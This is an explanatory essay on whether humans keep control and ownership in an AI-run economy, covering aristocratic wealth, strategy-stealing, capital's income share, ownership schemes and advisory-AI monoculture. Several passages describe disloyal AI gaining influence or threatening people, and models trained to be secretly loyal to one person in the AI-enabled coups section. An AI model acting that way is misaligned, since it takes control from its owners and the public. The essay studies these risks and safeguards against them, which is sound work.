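The British aristocracy stayed rich for longer than Millidge's argument suggests. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses probate records, which value the estates people leave at death, to track the wealth of hereditary peers. Their average wealth did not fall, either in absolute terms or relative to others, during the fall in farm prices from the 1870s, which historians had often blamed for the aristocracy's decline. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. By the 1980s the peers' wealth was recovering, and it eventually returned to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, though not as a share of the country's wealth.

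According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, peers' average wealth fell from a high of over £20 million in today's money in the early 20th century to about £5 million, which is still a fortune. The records also leave out property that families had tied up in legal settlements, including much of their land, so they probably understate how well the families did.

Some of this apparent success came from admitting new members. Between the wars, newly ennobled businessmen were much richer than the old landed peers, and their fortunes hid the older families' decline. The Brussels Times' *A dying breed?* reports that noble families make up only 54 of Belgium's 500 richest families but own 56% of the group's wealth. Some of those families, however, received their titles about a century ago, and the supermarket owner Jef Colruyt received his in 2012. A list of rich nobles also leaves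 out any noble family that lost its money.

Old and new British fortunes eventually fell to similar levels. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes this mainly to post-war politics and taxes, which affected other rich people as well as aristocrats. It links much of the peers' loss of political influence to new parties and to limits on the powers of the House of Lords. Many aristocrats therefore adapted to industrial capitalism well enough to stay rich, but could not keep their privileges once other people had gained political power. Human owners of an AI economy might similarly live comfortably for a long time before discovering that they no longer made the rules. However, AI systems can't vote, unlike British workers, and human voters could continue to deny them the vote.

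### If owners' AI is as good as anyone's

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the main argument that owners could keep their influence. Suppose disloyal AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. People could divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group had AI that was loyal to it and as capable as the disloyal AI, the loyal AI could copy whatever the disloyal AI did to gain money, land or computing power, and the group would keep the proceeds. By symmetry, each group should expect to do as well as the disloyal AI, so people would keep about 99% of the influence.

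Christiano calls the idea that people can always copy in this way the strategy-stealing assumption. It concerns flexible influence, meaning resources that people can use later for whatever they decide they want. He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but considers it a reasonable starting point, and he lists 11 ways it could fail. Several of them show what owners would need:

- **Loyal AI that is as capable as any other.** If the best systems can't be made loyal, a disloyal AI has a strategy that owners can't copy.
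- **Enough saving.** If a disloyal AI uses everything it has to gain more influence and people use only a tenth of what they have, the AI's share could rise from 1% to nearly 10%.
- **Protection against threats.** People need food and clean air. An AI that doesn't can threaten to destroy them, and people may have no equally frightening threat to make in return.
- **Protection against manipulation.** A loyal AI tries to do what its owner wants, so somebody who can change what she wants can redirect the AI too.

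In the example of the two companies, the owner whose company grows by 20% could copy her rival by dropping the human review, and grow by 25%. If her AI manager is loyal, it will keep working for her and her company will remain half of the combined size, so strategy-stealing protects her influence without requiring her to supervise anything.

She would find it hard to know whether the AI manager is loyal, because human review is one of her ways of finding out and she has just given it up. She could instead rely on tests before deployment, an independent AI checker or reviews of a small random sample, which might reduce growth by half a point instead of five. The company without review would then be only slightly ahead after 20 years. If no check works without slowing growth much more than that, she has to choose between falling behind competitors and trusting a system that she can't verify.

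The 100,000 shareholders may also want different things, so an AI manager that faithfully follows the board can still ignore most of them. However, people who hold a majority of resources can ban a strategy instead of copying it, if they can agree on the ban and detect anyone who breaks it.

### Whether owners' rights would last

A share or a title deed is worth something only while courts and police enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had practical reasons to look after their citizens, whom they needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Officials and soldiers could also refuse orders. If AI and robots did all these jobs, a government would have less to lose by ignoring people's rights, including their property rights.

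Duvenaud applied this to owners in his interview with Wiblin. He imagined a small group legally owning a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but neither producing anything nor deciding how it runs. At first they might live in luxury and meet little hostility. Later, when land or energy became scarce, others might resent a family that used an acre to support a few human brains when the same resources could run millions of digital minds. Duvenaud admitted he had no conclusive argument that owners would lose everything, and thought they might collect a small rent forever, but he was more confident that they would be vulnerable.

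Many people who contribute nothing to production have secure property. Children inherit houses, and retired people live on their investments. Governments protect this property partly because everyone else wants secure property too, and seizing pensioners' shares would alarm other investors. If AI-run companies depended on the same contracts and courts, they might have similar reasons not to take human owners' property. Keeping their promises to those owners would also take little of a much larger economy's output. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, paying them an amount equal to today's entire output would take 0.1% of the total.

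But retired people and heirs also have votes, and relatives who work, pay taxes and serve in the police, so their security doesn't clearly show what would happen if no human did any of those things. Even if people used only a tiny part of the economy's output, they might not be protected, because the land they live on could become valuable.

Even a small annual risk becomes serious over a long period. If a government had a 1% chance each year of cancelling owners' rights, those rights would have about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years and a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1% a year, they would have a 90% chance of lasting a century. Nobody knows the true risk, but owners could try to lower it while governments still depend on people, for instance by keeping humans in courts and police forces and making sure no single authority can command all the robots.

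### Signs to look for now

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. These figures would help, but a rise in any of them would show only that people were delegating more. Owners may delegate because AI has become more reliable, and may be able to take the decisions back whenever they like. Similarly, a fall in labour's share of income would not show whether the owners who receive the rest still have control.

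Researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar companies that review their AI managers to different degrees. They would need to include companies that failed, as the example of the 29 survivors shows, and to count harm to outsiders. They could examine what happened after boards overruled their AI managers, and whether any losses came from bad human decisions or from the delay. To test for something like a production web, they could trace how much of automated companies' output eventually reaches people and check whether shareholders who ask for dividends receive them.

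The public evidence up to December 2026 doesn't show competition forcing owners to give up control. Andon Market, a shop run by an AI, was still losing money in September, so its results give rival shopkeepers little reason to dismiss their human managers. Delegation to AI is further along in coding, but a programmer who lets Claude Code's automated check replace her own approvals may do so for safety as well as speed.

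A company could use a yearly drill to measure how much control its owners still have. The warehouse's board could switch off the AI manager for two days, let people run the business, and then report to shareholders how many parcels were late and how many customers left. If the disruption grew every year until the board could no longer risk the drill, shareholders would have good evidence that they were losing control, even if profits were at a record high.

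## How ownership could concentrate, and schemes to spread it

If a company's board can still switch off its AI manager, the company's owners keep control. Many people will share that control only if ownership stays dispersed, which is the third premise of the argument. At the end of 2025, Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell gave a much-discussed reason to doubt this premise in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They expect that once AI and robots can replace all human work, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at that point, or to their heirs.

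American shareholding is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of households owned 54% of the public shares that households held, while the poorest half owned 1%. But that 1% is about 1.3 million households, far too many to act as a single owner. Most of the warehouse company's shareholders could be rich without any of them being able to decide alone. Unequal wealth therefore deprives most people of income and votes long before it gives anyone sole control.

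### When machines stop needing workers

How unequal wealth becomes depends partly on how the economy divides its income between wages and capital, which means machines, buildings, software and everything else productive except labour. In the past, capital and labour have mostly needed each other. If a warehouse has two forklift drivers, a third forklift adds very little, so buying more forklifts lowers what each one earns and makes drivers more valuable. Robots that drive themselves aren't limited by the number of drivers, so the 401st robot can be nearly as useful as the 400th, as long as there are parcels to move.

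Economists measure how easily machines replace workers with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about σ% more machines per worker. The Cobb-Douglas production function, which early growth models used, sets σ at exactly one and so fixes the shares of income that go to labour and capital, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows other values. For output Y, capital K, labour L and a weight a between zero and one, it is:

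Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If firms pay for capital and labour according to what the last unit of each adds to output, then:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

More capital per worker reduces capital's share of income when σ is below one, because the exponent is then negative, and increases it when σ is above one. The table starts from an economy in which capital receives 40% of income.

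| σ | Capital's share with 10 times as much capital per worker | With 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 68% | 95% |
| 5 | 81% | 99% |

Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. If σ is 2, ten times as much capital per worker raises output about 3.5-fold and wages by 86%, but lowers labour's share from 60% to 32%. In a model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI capital raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, but lowers labour's share by about 1%. More AI reduces wages only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above about three.

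Most past estimates put σ below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But those studies, which go up to 2017, cover machines that mostly needed people to run them, so they are weak evidence about robots that can run without people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that the relevant elasticity is contested and that a single economy-wide figure may not be stable.

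Recent American figures also leave it unclear whether AI is raising capital's share of income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that labour's share of income in businesses outside farming fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics) reports a further fall to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest level yet. Most of this decline happened before AI could do much office work. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI. Housing and high profit margins may also explain part of the rise in capital's share.

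### Two households

Suppose two households live entirely on their capital. One owns 100 units and the other 10,000. Each earns 6% a year and spends 5 units a year. In the first year, the smaller household earns 6 units and saves 1, while the larger earns 600 and saves 595. After 50 years they own about 390 and 182,750 units, so the larger household has gone from 100 times as wealthy as the smaller to about 468 times.

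The ratio would never go above 595 in this example. The income from about 83 units of capital covers a household's spending of 5 units a year, and any capital beyond that grows by the full 6%. The smaller household starts with only about 17 units beyond that. If it spent 7 units a year instead of 5, it would run out of money in the 34th year and have no wages to live on.

The gap can grow without limit if the rich keep earning higher returns. If the larger household earned 8% and the smaller one still earned 6%, the ratio would reach about 1,200 after 50 years. Trammell and Patel think such a difference in returns is likely, because finding and checking good investments has fixed costs that a large investor can spread over more money. Many fast-growing companies also stay private, so small savers can't buy their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000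 to 19%. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or running data centres. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) had earlier proposed a theory in which automation raises the return on wealth and so makes its ownership more unequal.

Large fortunes have often shrunk because heirs divided or wasted them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests this could happen again but would probably not be enough. If a fortune grows by 6% a year and none of it is spent, it becomes 5.7 times as large in 30 years, so a couple with four children could leave each child more than the couple started with. Trammell and Patel also expect families to use trusts, and perhaps AI agents, to stop heirs from spending the money. Astral Codex Ten puts more hope in voters, who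 may be less tolerant of great fortunes once the economy no longer needs rich people to work or start companies.

### How far would it go?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share could rise a long way, but argues that it would approach 100% only if labour became worthless or capital grew forever. Savers want a reward for waiting, perhaps 3% a year, and AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear. A new machine would then have to earn at least 33% of its price every year, however many machines already existed. If returns fell below that, investors would stop adding capital, and its share might settle at 70% or 80%.

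Obsolescence may be a weaker obstacle than Albrecht suggests. If last year's robot loses value because this year's does the same work more cheaply, its owner can also replace it for less. The same amount of savings would then buy more capacity each year.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which people can still work but labour's share of income falls towards zero. As computing power expands, wages come to equal the cost of the computing needed to reproduce human work, while output keeps growing. According to Fortune (2026), much of today's work might never be automated because it wouldn't be important enough for growth. A hairdresser could keep her job and her pay while the owners of computing power received nearly all the new income.

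Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would need a steep, progressive tax on capital to limit inequality. Albrecht replies that workers could end up paying for it. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If a government takes half of all investment income, nobody will build a machine that earns less than 8%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

Workers could still gain if the government gave them the revenue. If wages were 20% of national income and the tax cut them by a tenth, workers would lose 2% of national income. If the tax raised 5% of national income and the government shared the revenue equally, most workers would receive more than they lost. Albrecht's objection is therefore strongest early on, when people still live mainly on wages.

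A country acting alone would also struggle to keep its capital. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year. Robots make such moves easier, because a factory that needs no workers can go almost anywhere.

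In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz discusses several critics who think Trammell and Patel worry about the wrong thing. One of them, the economist Tom Holden, would tax consumption because he cares more about differences in what people consume than in what they own. Mowshowitz himself wouldn't mind others owning galaxies if everyone lived well and in peace, but he takes seriously the danger that wealth becomes political power. Trammell and Patel have a good reply to Holden, which is that a consumption tax could fund an income for everyone, but only redistributing capital would also spread the power that comes with owning it.

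### Why AI could concentrate control faster

Savings and inheritance take decades to concentrate ownership, but the cost of computing could concentrate control of AI much sooner. Furendal's *Collective ownership of AI* (2024) cites estimates that training Google's Transformer model cost about $900 in 2017, while training its Gemini Ultra model cost about $190 million in 2023. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

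The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this with the personal computer in *All Watched Over* (2026). Californian hobbyists of the 1970s hoped that small, cheap machines would free people from the large computers of companies such as IBM. Computers did become small and cheap, but AI systems have so far become larger and more expensive. Barak worries that concentrated power could be the "default path", though he insists that people can choose otherwise.

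AI developers may also keep their best models for themselves or a few partners. The OECD cites Anthropic, which released its Mythos models only to selected companies because of cybersecurity concerns. Such concerns can be a good reason to restrict a model, but the companies with access still gain an advantage. If a developer used an unreleased model to run its own warehouses, other warehouse owners would have to compete against an AI manager they couldn't buy.

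A supplier can also withdraw a model that its customers already depend on. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, compare this to using a kill switch. One of Anthropic's co-founders gave an understandable commercial reason, saying it would be odd to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. But whatever a supplier's reason, the warehouse's 100,000 shareholders could suddenly lose their company's AI manager even if they owned every share.

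Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines these forces combining. In this scenario, governments that want to win an AI race give AI companies special legal treatment, which helps the companies take over much of the energy and logistics industries. The companies could then punish a whole country by refusing to serve it, like a national strike. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme and says the concentration depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading models.

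### Taking power without buying it

A small group might use AI to take control without owning much. Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs help from many soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that protection. Leaders could replace these people with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and governments or businesses could then adopt it without knowing about that loyalty. A few people could also have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

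None of this would appear in a list of shareholders. The head of an AI company might own very few shares, like the directors of the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1929, and still decide whom its models obey. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards on the systems themselves. They say developers should train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developers. They also want outside experts to look for hidden loyalties and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems. These precautions resemble the rule that several organisations must sign a robot update. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for such safeguards rests on reasoning about what AI could do.

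Those already in power might also neglect people they no longer need, as Kulveit and colleagues warned. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) look for evidence in states that depend on oil revenue. A ruler with oil wells can stay rich without the good schools, roads and courts that make people more productive. Oil states still need some people to run the wells and the army, but a ruler with AI and robots might need hardly anyone.

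However, oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014 and autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers' policies depend on the threats they see to their rule. This supports Drago and Laine's fear, because a ruler with robot police might see few threats.

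Norway is a more hopeful case. It was a stable democracy with an effective, honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries already fairly democratic did not. People would therefore do better to agree on how to share AI wealth before most of it arrives. Drago and Laine also want developers to build AI that makes people more useful at work, and they want stronger protection against AI disasters so that governments have less reason to centralise control.

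Trammell and Patel are less worried about losing democracy. They suggest that people the economy no longer needs could keep some power because they could still do serious damage. Jan Kulveit replied that this would give a government reason to see its own population as a danger and control it more tightly. His reply is persuasive, and votes and courts look like a better foundation for ordinary people's influence than threats do.

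### What 47 developers show

The market for AI models has become more competitive. According to the OECD, the number of language model developers rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%. It also found that the number of developers whose models offer the best quality for their price rose from two to eight in the three years to 2026, and that a model usually remains among the best for only a few months.

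Many developers now publish open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. If the warehouse company kept a tested open-weight model in reserve, it could keep operating after its usual supplier cut it off. This would protect the company better than having 47 suppliers to choose from, because the developer can't take back a copy the company already has. The company would still need computers and someone who knew how to run the model.

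This evidence counts against the idea that one company will inevitably control AI. But the number of developers is a poor guide to their market shares. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives an index of 10,000 for a monopoly. If 47 developers had equal shares, the index would be about 213. If three of them had 30% each and the other 44 divided the remaining 10% equally, it would be about 2,700, which is higher than the 2,500 for a market with four equal companies. The OECD says actual shares are hard to obtain.

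All the developers may also depend on the same few suppliers. Nvidia had 90% of the 2023 market for graphics chips, the main chips used for AI, and three companies had 74% of the market for cloud computing. Almost all the leading models come from the United States or China. The OECD's count compares models that customers can buy, so it can't show what companies keep for internal use.

A company's AI bill can rise even when prices fall, because an AI agent uses many more tokens, the small pieces of text customers pay for, than a chatbot. If the price per token falls by 80% but the warehouse's AI manager uses ten times as many tokens, the company pays twice as much as before.

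Even in a very competitive market, the only power customers have over a supplier is to leave. The warehouse company can use that power if it can move its records, retrain its supervisors and test a new AI manager within a few days. If switching takes six months, the supplier can treat it badly during that time. A useful measure of a supplier's power would therefore include both how long its customers take to switch and how many alternatives they have.

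### Who gets the income and who gets a say

Schemes to spread ownership can give people money, power over companies or both. Most are better at giving them money.

| Scheme | Income for ordinary people | Their say over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund like Norway's | Indirect, through public spending | Indirect, through elections |
| Public fund like Alaska's | A yearly payment to each resident | Indirect, through elections |
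| Investment account for each citizen | Returns on their own account | Small, and fund managers often cast the votes |
| Employee shares | Returns for employees only | Varies, and a trustee often casts the votes |
| Cooperative | Lower prices or a share of profits for members | One vote per member |
| Publicly owned AI | Cheap services, or profits for the public budget | Depends on how the government runs it |
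| Competition law | Lower prices | No vote, but more freedom to leave |

Norway's fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian, when Drago and Laine described it in 2025. Spending 3% of such a fund each year would provide about $9,000 per person. Replacing $20,000 of lost wages per person a year at the same rate would require a fund of about $667,000 per person, more than twice what Norway has. A country without large oil revenues would need many years to build such a fund, or would have to take shares in companies whose value was rising quickly.

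Alaska also invests oil money and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Everyone eligible gets the same amount, so the payment matters most to the poorest. In the two-household example, an extra payment of 5 units a year would cover each household's spending. Both fortunes would then grow by 6% a year, and the ratio between them would stay at 100 instead of rising to 468. But residents don't have a secure right to the money. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year.

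An account in a person's own name is harder to take away. The American government is putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 6% a year, this would grow to about $2,900 by age 18 and $44,000 by 65, which is useful but far too little to live on. The money goes into index funds, so the accounts give their owners little say in how companies are run. Trammell and Patel suggest larger grants to children who inherit little, which governments could pay for by taxing large inheritances. They also suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money and for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public.

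Employee ownership benefits few people in an automated company. The warehouse has only two supervisors, so a plan that gave employees 10% of its shares could make those two rich and give nothing to the packers whom the robots replaced. Freeman's advice to start such plans while companies still need many workers therefore makes sense, provided people keep their shares after they lose their jobs. Employees who own shares don't always get to vote them, either. In privately held American companies with employee share plans, a trustee votes the shares on most matters.

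A cooperative gives its members more of a say. Suppose 40,000 local customers owned the warehouse and had one vote each. A rich member couldn't buy more votes, and the members would remain even if the company no longer employed anyone. One vote in 40,000 would still rarely change the result, though. A cooperative also can't raise money by selling control to investors, so it is more realistic for a warehouse or a fleet of household robots than for a company that must spend billions on computing.

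Furendal discusses several ways for the public to own AI itself. Governments could fund research and offer prizes for models that anyone may use, provide a public alternative to private AI services, or buy shares in AI companies. The most radical option is to nationalise the companies. Some supporters argue that the public deserves a share because AI companies trained their models on everyone's data. Furendal points out that one person's data is worth almost nothing by itself, so paying people for it would disappoint them. He finds the case for public ownership more convincing if private AI companies could become powerful enough to threaten democracy.

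Private companies can promise to share their gains and later change their minds. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to a nonprofit. Astral Codex Ten praised the cap as one of the most responsible arrangements an AI company could adopt, and criticised OpenAI's plan to replace it. OpenAI has since dropped the cap.

Competition law can stop suppliers from abusing their position, though it doesn't give people shares or votes. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to prohibit the leading model developers from cutting off customers, or slowing their service, because those customers compete with them. American law has long imposed similar duties on railways and telephone companies. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already restricts such behaviour by large online platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend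 it to generative AI. The OECD recommends making AI products work together, so that customers can switch more easily, and examining acquisitions that might lock customers in. These measures would help the warehouse company keep control of its AI manager, but they wouldn't help people who own no part of any company.

### If the state becomes the owner

The main objection to a public fund is that it takes control from private owners and gives it to the state. Suppose every company had to issue new shares each year equal to 1% of its existing shares and give them to one national fund. If the fund never sold any, it would own 18% of every company after 20 years and 39% after 50. If the holders of 62% of the other shares in each company voted at that point, the fund would cast slightly more than half of the votes and so control every company in the country.

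Under state ownership, whoever controlled the government might also control every AI manager. Furendal accepts that a small political elite can abuse collective ownership in an undemocratic state. Trammell and Patel point out that state ownership needn't mean central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another using the state's capital. But citizens would have no part in decisions about production, and Trammell and Patel say spreading power is presumably the main reason to keep private property. Barak similarly argues that no government, company or AI should be in sole charge.

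Norway limits this danger by investing its fund abroad and holding no more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company. The fund can therefore collect profits from thousands of companies without running Norwegian business. A country that wanted to share in its own AI companies couldn't invest only abroad, but it could still limit its stake in each one.

The fund could also give up its votes and keep only the income, but this would give the other shareholders more power. If the fund held 39% of a company without voting, a founder with 20% of the shares would have about a third of the remaining votes. Non-voting shares therefore suit companies whose other shareholders each own a small stake, but would concentrate control further in companies with a dominant founder.

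A better arrangement would be to divide the shares among 20 separate funds and let each citizen choose one. On the same figures, each fund would own about 2% of every company after 50 years if citizens were spread evenly among the funds. Each fund could have its own elected board, and citizens could leave a fund that voted badly. The law could also require the funds to vote on a few matters that affect control, such as whether a company has tested its off-switch and how many faulty decisions its supervisors catch. Citizens could hold their fund shares in their own names to make the income harder to cut than Alaska's dividend.

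Even then, a government could change the law and take the shares, just as it could take private property. But people with no capital and no wages would already depend on the government for their income, so refusing to create a fund wouldn't make them independent. They would be safer with shares in their own names, a choice of funds, and courts that would enforce their rights. The 20 funds would protect them less if the funds' boards all asked the same AI model how to vote.

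## Whether AI that only advises leaves people in charge

Advisory AI, which recommends while a person keeps the right to decide, can undermine the argument for dispersed ownership even though it looks like the mildest form of automation. That argument assumes that owners decide independently of one another, which is false if they nearly always follow their advisers and most of them have the same one. Fund boards that all asked one AI model how to vote, and nearly always followed its answer, would not be deciding independently even though they had the legal right to ignore it.

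### Why people with the right to overrule seldom do

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call formal control "formal authority" and effective control "real authority". In their model, a principal such as a board can approve one of several projects or none. An agent looks into the projects and recommends one. The principal can also investigate them, but this takes time and effort.

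If the principal learns the facts, she picks the best project and earns B. If she doesn't, she accepts the recommendation, because she can't tell the projects apart and at least one of them would do serious damage. The agent's favourite project is worth only a fraction α of B to her on average. Her expected payoff is:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of investigating

Here E is the chance that she learns the facts and e is the chance that the agent does.

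Suppose the warehouse company's board must choose a site for a new depot, and the best site is worth $10 million. The AI adviser always knows the facts, so e is 1, and α is 0.9. The directors are busy and have only a 5% chance of learning the facts themselves. Before the cost of investigating, the board can expect $9.05 million. Without the adviser it could expect only $500,000, because it would not build unless it learned the facts itself. Rejecting advice the directors couldn't assess would therefore reduce the expected value by $8.55 million.

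In the simplest version of the model, α is also the chance that the board and the adviser prefer the same site. The board then overrules the adviser only when it knows the facts and disagrees, which happens in 0.5% of decisions. In another 9.5%, the company builds on a site that an informed board would have rejected, even though the directors have full formal authority in every case.

Better advice gives the directors less reason to check it. Learning the facts is worth (1 − αe)B, or $1 million here, so each percentage point added to the board's chance of learning them is worth $10,000. If α rose to 0.99, each point would be worth $1,000, and the directors might stop preparing for the meeting. That would be sensible as long as the advice stayed good, but they would be slow to notice if an update made it worse.

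Aghion and Tirole show that principals also give up real authority when they are responsible for too many things or have to decide quickly. Directors who don't look into the company until the annual report arrives usually have to approve the report, because they have no time left to do anything else. One good reason for bosses to hold back from overruling employees is that employees who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. That reason may not apply to an AI adviser, which would presumably analyse the next question just as thoroughly.

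The model gives mixed results for dispersed ownership. As with the audit, each of the 100,000 shareholders would gain very little from investigating, and under ordinary assumptions about costs they would investigate less than a sole owner would. But if each shareholder had a one in 20,000 chance of already knowing that the site floods, the chance that at least one of them knew would be over 99%. One informed owner is enough in the model because the owners all want the same thing and one can speak for the rest, but a real shareholder would have to persuade the others.

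Even an ignorant board has some leverage. Aghion and Tirole point out that if the agent can prove which projects would lose money, the principal can refuse to approve anything until she sees the proof. The warehouse's board could demand flood maps, builders' quotes and details of the rejected sites, if someone on the board could check them.

### One adviser for a hundred companies

Suppose 100 companies face the same kind of decision and each gets it wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least 50 of them err at once is less than one in 10²³. If they all follow one adviser that errs 10% of the time, the chance that all 100 err at once is 10%. This situation, in which many decision makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones, is called a monoculture.

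| How the 100 companies decide | Average number that err | Chance that at least 50 err together |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 10 | Practically zero |
| 40 follow one adviser and the rest decide alone | 10 | 0.7% |
| Five independent advisers have 20 followers each | 10 | 0.9% |
| All follow one adviser | 10 | 10% |
| All follow a better adviser that errs 5% of the time | 5 | 5% |

Sharing an adviser doesn't increase the average number of mistakes, but it makes them happen together. If each mistake costs one company $1 million and harms nobody else, the average total loss is the same whether or not the companies share an adviser. But if each mistake closes a warehouse for a month, customers can cope with ten closures at once but not with 100. The better adviser in the last row halves the number of mistakes but makes a collective failure far more likely than if each company decided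 alone. People might reasonably accept that risk for advice on parcel prices but not on hospital supplies.

Sharing an adviser can leave companies worse off even without a disaster. Much of this research began with Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which studied two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it. If both use it, any mistake in the ranking affects both firms, and the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice instead of adding new information through its own judgement.

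*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of all job seekers are highly productive and each of two firms hires a quarter of the job seekers. Each firm's AI reads either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If one reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both read the same document, the figure is 69%, which with 1,000 job seekers means about ten fewer highly productive hires at each firm.

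### How alike the models are

Companies could avoid a monoculture by using different models, if those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models on a public leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

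Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of this difference is harmless, because good rankings should agree about who is unsuitable.

Shared mistakes limit what a company gains by polling several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) found that how often models all fail on the same question depends on the subject. All the models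 failed on about 5% of one set of maths problems, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that attempted them.

These measurements may exaggerate the similarity. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards. Models agree partly because some questions are hard for all of them. After Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, much of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard and misses the blind spot. For example, OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and the similarity appeared only after they added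 models from other companies.

The 100 companies fail together whether their advisers failed because of a shared blind spot or because the question was hard, so the cause makes little immediate difference to them. It does affect the remedy, because switching to another model can help only with the blind spot.

### Forecasters and their advisers

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison with human judgement. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the models'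 correlation.

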